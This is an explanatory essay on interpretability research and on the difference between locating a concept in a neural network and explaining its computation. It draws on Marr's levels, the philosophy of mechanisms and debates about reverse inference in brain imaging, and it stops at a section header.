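# Finding where a neural network represents a concept, and whether that explains how it works

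## Locating a concept and explaining a computation

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training process, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them until the program does well on its training examples. Developers therefore know how they trained a network and can measure what it does, but mostly cannot say how it works.

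In much interpretability research, a researcher picks a concept, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful, and searches for the part of the network that carries information about it or that a behaviour depends on. This kind of finding is called a localization. Brain scientists have reported similar findings since at least 1861, when Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area of the frontal cortex. They have argued for much of that time about what the findings show.

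Finding where a network represents a concept does not show what algorithm the network uses, meaning the sequence of steps that turns its input into its output. Someone can know which file on a computer holds a finished tax return without knowing how the program calculated the tax.

### Inside a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability for each possible next token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 that passes these lists through a stack of layers. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed after training. A researcher with full access to a model can read and overwrite any activation, which neuroscientists cannot do with a living brain.

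Each token position has its own running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Two kinds of parts read from it and add to it. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one token computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then brings in a weighted mixture of information from them. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately and transform the information already there. Their individual elements are what people usually mean by a language model's neurons. Because heads and MLPs only add to the stream, its value at any layer equals the token's initial list plus the sum of everything they have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats this additive structure as central because it lets a researcher ask what each part contributed.

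Concepts rarely line up with single neurons, and one neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. According to the superposition hypothesis, which is still unproven for large models, a network represents many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations (a pattern across many neurons) instead of its own neuron. Researchers call a direction or unit a feature once they have given it a human-readable label. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many candidates, only a few of which are active at once.

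The label may only record which inputs activate the feature. Barez and colleagues call something a feature only if changing it also changes behaviour related to the concept. Even then, they warn, it may be one of several representations of the same concept. For example, a direction that turns a model's refusals on and off may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

### Attribution, probing and ablation

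Attribution gives each input, or each internal part, a score for how much it contributed to one output. Suppose a model classifies the review "a dull, overlong film" as negative. An attribution method might give "dull" a score of 0.6, "overlong" 0.3 and the other words scores close to zero. Some methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input changed very slightly. Others remove words and run the model again. The scores rank the parts by influence, as the method defines it, but don't show how the model computes the output from them.

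A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations. To look for grammatical number, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, records the activations at one layer, and labels each sentence singular or plural. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence as plural if the total passes a threshold. The researcher sets the weights by training the probe on the labeled sentences, then tests it on new ones. A high score means that a simple formula can extract the information from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the network does so. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare probing to recovering a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough decoder might succeed, but that would not be evidence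 that the pond represents the word.

Ablation removes part of a network, or replaces its activations with zero or an average value, and measures what changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher might copy an activation from a prompt about the capital of France into a prompt about the capital of Italy, to see whether the answer changes to Paris. Because both methods intervene on the network, a change in the output shows that the output depends on the altered part, at least under that intervention. It does not show what the part does, and later parts sometimes compensate for the damage, which can hide its contribution.

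### Two systems with the same location

Two hypothetical systems each receive two digits from 0 to 9 and output whether they sum to 10 or more. The right answer is yes for 45 of the 100 ordered pairs: one that starts with 1, two that start with 2, and so on up to nine that start with 9. One system, the adder, adds the digits and compares the sum with 10. The other, the table, stores all 100 answers and looks up the one it needs. In both systems, the same unit holds the answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no, and determines the output.

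A probe on that unit scores 100% in both systems. Fixing the unit at "no" leaves both systems right about the 55 pairs with smaller sums and wrong about the other 45, so their accuracy falls to 55%. In both, copying the unit's activation from a run on 7 and 8 into a run on 2 and 3 changes a correct "no" to a false "yes", and attribution gives the unit full credit for the output. These measurements cannot distinguish the adder from the table, even if they are repeated more carefully or on all 100 pairs.

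Then somebody enters 12 and 3. The adder gets 15 and answers yes. The table has no row for 12, so its answer can only be right by luck.

A researcher who called this unit "the addition unit" would be wrong about both systems. The table does no addition, and the adder does its addition before the unit, which only holds the answer. Telling the two systems apart takes evidence about what happens before the unit or about inputs on which the two procedures disagree. Real networks seldom pass an answer through a single unit, and a trained network might memorize the answers for some pairs and compute the others.

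### Marr's three levels

The usual vocabulary for this difference comes from David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, Marr (1982) held that fully understanding an information-processing system requires understanding it at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The computational level covers what a device does and why. A cash register adds because the rules of a fair bill require addition: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and a refund cancels a purchase. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register adds, for instance by using Arabic numerals, working from the right and carrying. The hardware level covers the gears or transistors. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the cash register on different hardware,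 and several algorithms can usually do the same task.

On the 100 digit pairs, the adder and the table match at the computational level but use different algorithms. The unit they share belongs to the hardware level, as localization mostly does, because it picks out a layer, a unit or a direction in a particular network. Marr placed neuroanatomy and most of neurophysiology at this level. He allowed that recordings from neurons can help show which representations a brain uses, and a good probe may likewise reveal something about how a network represents a concept. But he advised "extreme caution" in inferring algorithms from physiological findings.

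Marr judged whether someone understood a computation by whether they could write the program for it. He asked his readers to imagine that physiologists had found the grandmother cell, a neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. They would know that the cell existed, but not why it existed or how the brain built it from the outputs of other cells. Physiologists had already reported cells that responded to hands, and Marr remarked that this had not enabled anyone to program a hand detector. Similarly, someone who knew only about the digit unit could not write either the adder or the table.

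Marr looked for evidence about algorithms more in how a system behaves at the limits of its performance, where different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways. Evidence of this kind was the main reason he and Tomaso Poggio concluded that the brain does not use their first algorithm for stereo vision. The question about 12 and 3 works in the same way.

Researchers still disagree about how independent Marr's levels are, and *Representation biases* (2025) traces the debate through several decades of philosophy and neuroscience. The digit example assumes only Marr's own modest view that the levels loosely constrain one another, so that knowing the hardware narrows down the possible algorithms but doesn't determine which one is used.

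### What a mechanism is

Philosophers of science define "mechanism" more strictly than people do in everyday speech. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce the change from a starting condition to a finishing one. Its standard example is the signal between two nerve cells. One cell releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across the gap, bind to receptors on the other cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. The organization includes the order and timing of these activities and the short distance between the cells.

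An explanation of a mechanism has to include all of its parts and what they do. Machamer and colleagues argue that what penicillin does, rather than penicillin itself, cures pneumonia. In a diagram that reads A → B → C, the arrows represent what the parts do, so a missing arrow leaves a gap in the explanation. Ablating the digit unit supplies one part and the arrow from it to the output, but not the arrow from the two digits to the unit, which is where the adder and the table differ.

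Localization can help scientists find mechanisms. Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* describes two strategies biologists have relied on: decomposition, which divides a system into its functional and structural components, and localization, which assigns specific functions to specific structures. It treats both as useful but fallible. Bechtel's later summary, *Dynamics and Decomposition* (1997), describes a common path in which scientists first assign a whole activity to one component, as Broca did with speech. When that account falls short, they propose several components with different tasks, as Carl Wernicke did for language in 1874, and often later add feedback between them. On this view, a crude localization is useful because it is easy to correct.

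Bechtel also warns that investigators can take their list of tasks from the wrong source. James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed with arms that swing outwards as the flywheel speeds up, closing the steam valve. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, calculating a correction and adjusting the valve. An investigator who looked inside Watt's governor for a part that does the calculation would not find one. The governor's parts have distinct tasks, but these are different from the steps in the computer program.

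Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains explanations that fit neither localization nor decomposition. If they are right, some good explanations may not include a location at all.

Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, combines the philosophers' definition of a mechanism with Marr's levels. In his account, the mechanism that explains a computation consists of an algorithm and the physical parts that carry it out. Much of what neuroscientists call a mechanism doesn't meet this standard. Van Bree classes three kinds of result as "premechanistic": brain activity that correlates with a mental function, interventions that show where in the brain the function depends on, and even a map of the order in which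 regions pass information along. His test is whether an account can answer questions about what would happen if things were different, using only the parts that produce the function. A speedometer's pointer would fail because it predicts a car's speed very well but plays no part in making the car move.

Van Bree's example of an account that explains a computation is a model of how monkeys judge which way a field of dots is moving. Neurons in one visual area respond to leftward or rightward motion, a second area accumulates the difference between the two signals over time, and the monkey chooses a direction when the total reaches a threshold. The model specifies the parts and the operations, and it predicted the monkeys' choices, their reaction times and the activity of the neurons.

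### Five claims about a part of a network

These distinctions give a ladder of five claims. Each asserts something that the evidence for the one before it does not establish.

| Claim | In the digit systems | True of |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The information is readable here | A probe can read the verdict off the unit | Both |
| 2. The system uses it | Overwriting the unit changes the output | Both |
| 3. This part plays this role | The unit holds the finished verdict and does no adding | Both |
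| 4. The parts are organized into this algorithm | Earlier parts form the sum and compare it with ten | The adder only |
| 5. Therefore this safety conclusion holds | The system is safe to use on numbers above 9 | The adder, if it can also read and store such numbers |

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate the first four claims in much the same way, using examples from both brains and artificial networks. One example shows the difference between the first claim and the second. Information about what kind of object a person is looking at can be read from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorize the object.

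Experiments on mice illustrate the step from roles to organization. The mice planned a movement and then waited before making it. During the wait, a motor area in each half of the brain held activity that predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either half can hold the plan and restore it in the other. Neither a single silencing experiment nor the knowledge that both areas mattered could have shown this.

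A safety conclusion does not always need the support of all four claims. An alarm that flags suspicious outputs for human review may need only a readable signal. A promise about how a model will behave in untested conditions usually needs much more. Even the right algorithm can leave that promise unsupported, as the last row of the table shows, because an adder with room for only one digit per number would also fail on 12 and 3.

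### The word "mechanistic"

The label "mechanistic interpretability" does not reliably mark work that has reached the fourth claim. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four meanings in use, two technical and two cultural. The narrow technical meaning requires causal mechanisms inside the network, while the broad one covers any study of a model's internals. One cultural meaning covers work from a particular community with roots in AI safety, and the other covers AI interpretability as a whole.

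Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of circuits, meaning groups of connected parts that carry out a task, from the heat maps of important pixels that then dominated interpretability in computer vision. Early definitions compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The community then moved on to language models, where other researchers had been probing and ablating networks for years under different names, and the term came to cover their work too.

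Some researchers want to narrow the term "mechanistic" again, reserving it for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the field's early work, including one of its best-known results, on induction heads. Given the text "ABABA", these attention heads help a model predict "B" by looking back to what followed "A" before. This explains only part of the path, because it leaves out how the model recognizes the repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "B" to its prediction.

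Recent surveys distinguish locating a concept from explaining a computation in different ways. Barez and colleagues require that the work deal with a model's internals and support causal claims through interventions. Overwriting the digit unit meets both conditions but supports nothing beyond the second claim on the ladder. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask for the mechanisms behind generalization, that is, how a model solves a whole class of problems. They count a network as understood when that knowledge lets people predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal with it. The demand for prediction would distinguish the adder from the table. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) aim to translate a network's computations into algorithms that people can understand. They list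 feature localization among the tasks that contribute to this aim but do not achieve it.

Other recent work ties understanding more closely to location. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) holds that the more extensively a system supports localisation, the greater its mechanistic interpretability. This is sensible advice for designers, since a network with its functions in known places should be easier to take apart. But it fails as a measure of understanding in the digit example, where both answers sit in one known unit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a practical survey of language-model research, sorts papers by the kind of part they study, how they located it and how they used it to steer the model. Its summary has no column for the algorithm. A survey of interventions may not need one, but the omission suggests how much research can be done with locations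 alone.

Barez and colleagues describe localization as "a useful starting point for mechanistic understanding, but not a self-contained analysis". They reason that a transformer can hold the same information in many parts at once and use different parts for different inputs, so a part with a strong causal effect may be a small piece of the mechanism. They also say there has been little testing of the assumption, held by many interpretability researchers, that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer.

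## What an active region tells you: reverse inference in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates which parts of the brain are more active by tracking changes in blood oxygen. In a typical experiment, volunteers lie in a scanner and do two tasks that differ in one respect, such as reading words and looking at meaningless symbols. Researchers then look for regions that are more active during the first task. Concluding that reading activates these regions is a forward inference, which goes from a mental process to brain activity.

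In a reverse inference, a researcher sees that a brain region is active and concludes that a mental process linked to that region is under way. If this worked reliably, a scanner could show whether someone making a moral judgment relies on emotion, or whether a shopper really wants a product. An interpretability researcher reasons the same way when they see that a feature labelled "deception" is active and conclude that the model is deceiving someone.

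### Poldrack's argument

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack (2006) described an "epidemic" of reverse inference in brain-imaging papers. The argument has three steps:

1. In this experiment, task A activated region Z.
2. In earlier studies, region Z was active when people were engaged in process X.
3. Therefore task A engages process X.

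Logicians call this affirming the consequent. Rain comes with clouds, but a cloudy sky doesn't prove that it is raining. The argument would be valid only if region Z were never active without process X.

Some studies based their main conclusion on this argument. In one, people punished partners who had cheated them in an economic game. Punishing activated the dorsal striatum, a region linked to reward, so the researchers inferred that it was rewarding. In another, rats had more activity in the striatum while suckling their pups than after a dose of cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. More often, authors used reverse inference informally to explain activity in a region where they had not expected it. Poldrack admitted that he had done this too.

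Poldrack did not want researchers to give up reverse inference. Scientists often reason from an effect to a likely cause, which philosophers call abduction. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, Poldrack (2013) called it unfortunate that the phrase "reverse inference fallacy" had begun to appear in peer reviews. The philosophers Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish a weak form of reverse inference, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong form, which gives a reason to accept it. Picking out a hypothesis takes little more than a suggestive association, but a reason to accept it requires some idea of how probable it is.

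### Putting a number on it

That probability depends on how often the region is active when the process is present and how often it is active when the process is absent. It also depends on the prior, meaning the probability that the process was under way before anyone looked at the scan. Bayes' theorem combines them:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / [P(Z | X) × P(X) + P(Z | not X) × P(not X)]

Here X is the process, Z is activity in the region, and the vertical bar means "given".

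The arithmetic is easier with odds. The Bayes factor is P(Z | X) divided by P(Z | not X), and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. The Bayes factor therefore measures the region's selectivity, or how much more often it is active with the process than without it. A factor of 1 means the activity is no evidence either way. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, between 3 and 10 moderate, and above 10 strong.

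Poldrack tried this on a popular inference, that activity in Broca's area means a person is using language. The BrainMap database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. Poldrack centred a cube 20 mm wide on a point in the left inferior frontal gyrus and counted the comparisons that reported activity inside it. These were 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and 199 of the other 2,353 (8.5%). The Bayes factor is 2.3, so activity there would raise even odds that a person is using language to 2.3 to 1, a probability of 0.69.

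Researchers tend to use reverse inference when the task does not directly manipulate the process, and in those cases the prior should be well below 50%. Activation would raise a prior of 10% to only about 20%. Even within BrainMap, where language studies were common, most of the comparisons that activated the cube (199 of 365) did not involve language.

Smaller regions were more selective. A 4 mm cube around the same point had a Bayes factor of 4.5, which is only moderate evidence and raises even odds to a probability of 0.82. A 40 mm cube had a factor of 1.7, which raises them to 0.63. The anatomical region that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so Poldrack expected many everyday reverse inferences to be weak.

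These figures also depend on how the database classified the experiments. BrainMap used broad headings such as language, memory and attention, while psychological theories deal with much narrower processes. Poldrack thought powerful reverse inferences would require a more detailed list of mental processes.

### The voters and the insula

On November 11, 2007, The New York Times published an opinion article, "This Is Your Brain on Politics", about brain scans of people looking at presidential candidates. Poldrack's lecture slides, *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*, reproduce some of its claims. Pictures of Fred Thompson, a Republican, increased activity in the inferior frontal cortex, which the article linked to empathy. People who disliked the Democrat John Edwards had more activity in the insula, and the article took this as evidence of disgust.

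The inferior frontal cortex contains Broca's area, so a reader could just as well have concluded from the BrainMap counts that Thompson made voters think about words.

Three days later the newspaper printed a reply from 17 cognitive neuroscientists, including Poldrack. They wrote that most brain regions are involved in many mental states, so activity in one region cannot definitively show which state a person is in. For example, the article had treated amygdala activity as a sign of anxiety, but arousal and positive emotions activate the amygdala too. They also complained that the study had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail to evaluate the study.

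In 2011 the same newspaper ran an article that interpreted activity in the insula as love for an iPhone. Four years earlier, it had published an interpretation of insula activity as disgust at a politician. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied to the 2011 article that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies.

Researchers still warn about reverse inference. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a 2025 guide to a method that measures brain activity with light, explains that fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, but so do learning, surprise and attention.

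### Attempts to strengthen the inference

When the prior is weak, researchers can try to start with a better one. Poldrack recommended choosing tasks that very probably engage the process and looking for behaviour that supports the same conclusion. His example was a 2001 study of moral dilemmas by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that some dilemmas engage emotion more than others. They also found that people were slow to approve of actions such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others, and took this slowness as a sign of emotional conflict.

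Even this combination has been disputed. In *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, Quinlan and Cohen (2025) point out that the brain activity differed between types of dilemma, not between the answers people gave. They also object that Greene and colleagues decided in advance which answers went against emotion. If that decision was wrong, the response times support the brain data much less than they seem to.

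Florian Hutzler proposed calculating the probability within one kind of task instead of across all of brain imaging. Activity in a region that responds to pain, disgust and surprise might still be good evidence of pain in an experiment that applies either a hot or a lukewarm object to the skin, since disgust and surprise would rarely arise there. Poldrack accepted this analysis, and had made a similar point with Anthony Wagner in 2004. But researchers hardly ever have data from very similar tasks when they make a reverse inference. Hutzler's method also works best when they already know which processes to expect, and they usually make a reverse inference because they don't know.

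The philosopher Edouard Machery has defended a comparative reading, on which the activity only has to favour one process over a named rival. Suppose a region is active in 60% of tasks that involve one process and 10% of tasks that involve the other. Its activity then favours the first over the second by a factor of six, even if dozens of other processes also activate the region. This standard is much easier to meet, but if the true process is not among those compared, the result may be the "best of a bad lot", a phrase Calzavarini and Cevolani borrow from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen.

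Other researchers have tried to measure selectivity across the whole literature. Neurosynth, which Tal Yarkoni, Poldrack and colleagues introduced in 2011, automatically collects the coordinates of brain activity from published articles and tags each article with the words it uses often. For a word such as "pain", it compares the coordinates in articles that use the word often with those in articles that don't. Neurosynth's *Frequently Asked Questions* admits that this is crude. The program cannot distinguish an increase in activity from a decrease, and an article that mentions pain may be about emotional pain. Neurosynth relies on the large number of articles to average out such errors, and the *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the resulting maps for broad topics are reasonably close to those from more careful reviews.

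Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping*, worked from the original scans instead. They took 30 studies with 837 participants, labelled the experimental conditions with terms from a shared vocabulary, and trained classifiers to predict the terms from brain activity. The classifiers also worked on studies left out of the training, so they had learned more than the quirks of particular experiments. But most of the terms described what people saw, heard or did, such as looking at faces or moving the left hand, and the studies had too little in common to cover much of higher cognition. The result shows that careful reverse inference is possible for some broad categories, but not that it can detect something as specific as empathy for Fred Thompson.

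### Is the dorsal anterior cingulate selective for pain?

Neurosynth soon became the subject of a dispute about what "selective" means. The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex (dACC) lies on the inner surface of the brain, just above the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Researchers had linked it to pain, but also to executive control, conflict between possible responses, and salience (roughly, how much something stands out).

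Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, agreed that pain, conflict, executive control and salience all activate the dACC. They argued that earlier researchers were wrong to rely on forward inference, and used Neurosynth's reverse inference maps to check eight points spaced along the region. Pain was statistically significantly associated with activity at seven of the points, conflict at one, and executive control and salience at none. Among all the psychological terms in the database, "pain" ranked first at six of the eight points.

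Within days, Yarkoni (2015) objected in *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*. Yarkoni accepted that part of the dACC is associated with pain, as the first Neurosynth paper had already reported. But Lieberman and Eisenberger had ranked the terms by z-score, which measures how confident we can be that an association exists, not how strong it is. A weak association can get a high z-score if enough studies have looked at it, and many studies have looked at pain. When Yarkoni ranked the terms by strength, other terms ranked above "pain" at most places in the dACC. At one location, the top terms were "aversive" and "anxiety disorders". Lieberman and Eisenberger had also used only three groups of rival terms in their main comparison, although the database contained more than 3,000 terms.

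The prior made an even larger difference. Neurosynth's website used a prior of 50% for every term, to make the maps easier to compare, but "pain" appeared in only about 3.5% of the studies and "motor" in about 18%. A Bayes factor of 4 turns a prior of 50% into 80%, but a prior of 3.5% into only 13%. In a second reply, *Still not selective*, Yarkoni recalculated the maps with the actual frequencies. He found that the probability of "pain" given activity was at most 10% in most of the dACC, and that "motor" was more probable than "pain" throughout the region.

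Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that by "selective" they meant that pain activates the dACC more reliably than the other candidates they considered, not that only pain activates it. They also said they were looking for accumulated evidence of an association and were not interested in comparing effect sizes. Yarkoni replied that nobody can infer pain from activity without saying how probable pain is, which requires a prior.

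In *Pain in the ACC?*, a 2016 letter, Wager, Atlas and colleagues examined one of the points that Lieberman and Eisenberger had found to be selective for pain. They read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity within 8 mm of that point. Only 12% of the studies concerned pain, and half concerned cognition. According to a later review, *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*, attention accounted for 19%, memory and emotion for 12% each, and language for 8%.

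The 12% figure also partly reflects which topics scientists choose to study, not just selectivity, and pain may be more or less common in life than in the literature. Yarkoni conceded that neither 3.5% nor 50% is likely to be a realistic prior. Still, anyone who had inferred pain from activity at that point in the brain would have been wrong about roughly seven studies in eight. Neurosynth has since renamed its "reverse inference" maps "association test" maps, and its creators call the old name a mistake.

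### A reliable sign or the process itself

Even if the claim about pain had held up, and activity at some location in the dACC accompanied only pain, it would still be unclear what that activity did.

The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf, in *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, distinguishes two kinds of reverse inference. In a predictive reverse inference, researchers treat brain activity as a reliable sign of a mental process. In a functional one, they also hold that the sign is reliable because the activity is the process at work. Weiskopf compares predictive signs to biomarkers in medicine. Doctors use a blood protein called haemoglobin A1C to diagnose diabetes, but a high A1C level results from high blood sugar and does not cause the disease.

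In Weiskopf's example, one neural process carries out a mental process and reliably triggers a second neural process. If the two neural processes always occur together, they are equally good signs of the mental process and have the same Bayes factor, but only the first supports a functional inference. Counting how often each is active can't tell them apart, because the difference lies in what causes what. A region may also carry out a mental process and still be a poor sign of it, because it carries out many others too.

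A predictive inference needs only the first of the five claims on the ladder, that the information is readable here. A functional inference also needs the second and third, that the system uses the activity and that the activity plays this particular role.

Machine learning makes it easy to mistake activity that predicts a mental process for activity that plays a part in it, because a classifier can use either. In *What Decoding Can't Do*, Weiskopf cites a study that could detect the processing of rewards and punishments in 30% of the small volumes into which a scanner divides the brain. These volumes were spread over almost every major division of the brain, and Weiskopf argues that the result does not justify concluding that they all process rewards and punishments.

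A predictive sign can be valuable in its own right. Weiskopf suggests that a brain signature of deception might be good enough to use as legal evidence even if it isn't how the brain produces an intention to deceive.

### A labelled feature in a language model

To label a feature, researchers usually run a large collection of text through a model and pick out the passages that activate the feature most. A person or another language model then describes what those passages have in common. Unlike forward inference in brain imaging, this procedure starts from the activity, but it uses only the strongest activity in one collection of text.

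Suppose the 20 passages that most activate a feature all involve deception, so a researcher labels the feature "deception". Someone then tests the feature on 1,000 passages that involve deception and 100,000 that don't. It is active on 600 of the first group (60%) and 2,000 of the second (2%). The Bayes factor is 30, far higher than for any of Poldrack's cubes. Yet the label is wrong for most of the 2,600 passages that activate the feature. Only 600 of them (23%) involve deception, because deception is rare in the sample.

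Counting only strong activations may help, much as shrinking the cube did. If the feature exceeded a higher threshold on 100 passages with deception and 50 without, two-thirds of the detections would be right, but the feature would miss 90% of the passages with deception. Labeling the feature from its top 20 passages would reveal neither the false detections nor the misses.

Neuroscientists have to estimate selectivity from published experiments, but language-model researchers can run as many passages through a model as they like and count how often the representation is active. They can include passages that are easily confused with deception, such as fiction, sarcasm and honest mistakes, which amounts to Machery's comparison with the rivals chosen in advance. They can also apply Hutzler's idea by measuring these rates separately for each kind of text the model will handle. It is harder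 to decide which passages count as deception, and a broad label causes the same trouble as BrainMap's broad headings.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that the sentences that most activate a neuron can be misleading about what it represents. In BERT, an early transformer, these sentences often seemed to share one simple concept, but when the researchers drew them from a different collection of text, the same neuron seemed to stand for something else. This was partly because each collection covered only a narrow range of English. The researchers recommended testing a neuron's label on several collections.

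Later work has made the problem measurable. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) rates a feature's description partly by whether the feature responds to the described concept and partly by whether it responds to anything else. These correspond to the two rates in Bayes' theorem. Puri and colleagues found that good descriptions were harder to produce for features from sparse autoencoders than for individual MLP neurons.

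Even a description that passed both tests would support only a predictive inference. A feature that is active whenever a passage involves deception may be responding to the subject of the text, so it could be just as active when the model summarizes a news story about fraud as when it lies to a user. Calling it the model's own deception is a functional inference, which needs evidence of how the feature affects the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) looked for such evidence in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* by changing features and observing what the model wrote. They found that descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature often failed to capture its effect on the output. Descriptions based on the words that a feature makes more likely captured this effect better, and combining the two kinds worked best overall.

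## Whether brain location can decide between theories of the mind

Psychologists would still disagree about how mental processes work even if they had a map showing which brain region each process uses. Some philosophers and psychologists think the map would hardly help settle these disagreements. Others think brain imaging has already made some theories more probable than their rivals.

### The sceptics

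In 1999 the philosopher Jerry Fodor wrote an essay for the London Review of Books, "Let Your Brain Alone", about the many newspaper articles on where things happen in the brain. He was willing to assume the findings were correct, and asked why anyone should care about them.

In the essay, Fodor separated the question of whether mental functions have their own places in the brain from the question of where those places are. He took the first seriously because it bears on a centuries-old dispute about whether all thinking is made of the same elements. If a brain does different tasks in different places, it may well do them in different ways. But he could not find any question about the mind that depended on where the places were. To understand an engine, you need to know that the carburettor mixes air into the petrol, but not where the carburettor is, unless you plan to take it out. Fodor allowed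 that brain surgeons have a similar reason to care about location. He also worried that scanning, which is expensive, took money and graduate students away from other research on the mind.

The two digit systems support Fodor here, since moving the answer unit to another layer would not turn the adder into the table. But Graham Kemp replied in a letter to the magazine that it would be useful to discover that the carburettor is connected to the inlet port. Finding a part can lead to finding its inputs and outputs, which belong in an explanation.

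The psychologist William Uttal went further in *The New Phrenology* (2001), which questions whether there is anything to locate. The title refers to Franz Joseph Gall, who, according to *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, divided the cortex into 27 organs for faculties such as wit and love of offspring, and linked them to bumps on the head. Uttal thought modern researchers had better instruments but the same doubtful list of faculties. According to a 2002 review of the book by Kljajevic, Uttal argued that psychologists have never properly defined the processes they want to locate, and that introspection, behavioural tests and scans cannot separate the mind into components. Even classical conditioning, the simplest form of learning, involves more than one brain region. If Uttal is right, attention may be a property of the whole system, with no particular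 location in the brain.

The cognitive psychologist Max Coltheart made a narrower and more practical objection. In *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?* (2006), he claimed that no imaging study had yet produced data that could distinguish between competing psychological theories, and he challenged other researchers to name one that had. They had to start with two theories stated in purely psychological terms, show that one predicted a certain pattern of brain activity and the other predicted its absence, and then produce a scan that favored one theory over the other. The scan did not have to prove either theory.

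One proposed test case concerned people who fail to notice an object because they are attending to something else. They may never perceive it (inattentional blindness), or perceive it and immediately forget it (inattentional amnesia). In 1999 Geraint Rees and colleagues scanned volunteers who saw letters printed over pictures. When the volunteers attended to the letters, real words and meaningless strings of consonants produced different brain activity. When they attended to the pictures, the difference disappeared, as expected if they had not read the words at all. The lecture slides *interpretazione dati fMRI*, on Coltheart's paper, give one of his objections. A related word printed over a picture affects how quickly people respond, so they seem to read some words that they are trying to ignore. Because this behavioural evidence pointed the other way, the scans did not settle the matter.

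Other candidates failed because the theories did not predict anything about the brain. Page (2006) argued in *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* that this is often so, and that imaging data are then the wrong way to choose between theories. *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?* (2013) describes a related mistake, the "consistency fallacy", which is counting a scan as support for a theory even though no possible result of the experiment would have contradicted the theory.

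The philosopher Adina Roskies replied in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships* (2009) that Coltheart had set an impossible task, because a theory that never mentions the brain cannot predict a pattern of brain activity by itself. It needs an added assumption linking function to brain structure, for example that activity in the same structures is evidence of the same function and activity in different structures is evidence of different functions. Coltheart had accepted that some systematic mapping between function and structure exists.

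Roskies applied this to a proposal by Carlo Umiltà about attention. People can direct their attention deliberately, or something like a flash of light can capture it. Psychologists disagree about whether one cognitive system handles both. Imaging studies suggested that the two kinds of attention use different brain networks, but Coltheart dismissed this as a result about brain systems, not cognitive ones. Given the bridging assumption, though, finding two networks makes it more likely that there are two cognitive systems.

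Coltheart had also compared the mind to software and argued that you can't learn anything serious about a program from the computer's hardware. Roskies answered that brains are not all-purpose computers. Damage to one small area often disrupts a particular ability and spares others, which would be surprising if any part of the brain could do anything. Roskies seems right, but the evidence about attention still supports only a conclusion about how many systems there are, not about how either one works.

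### Henson's forward inference

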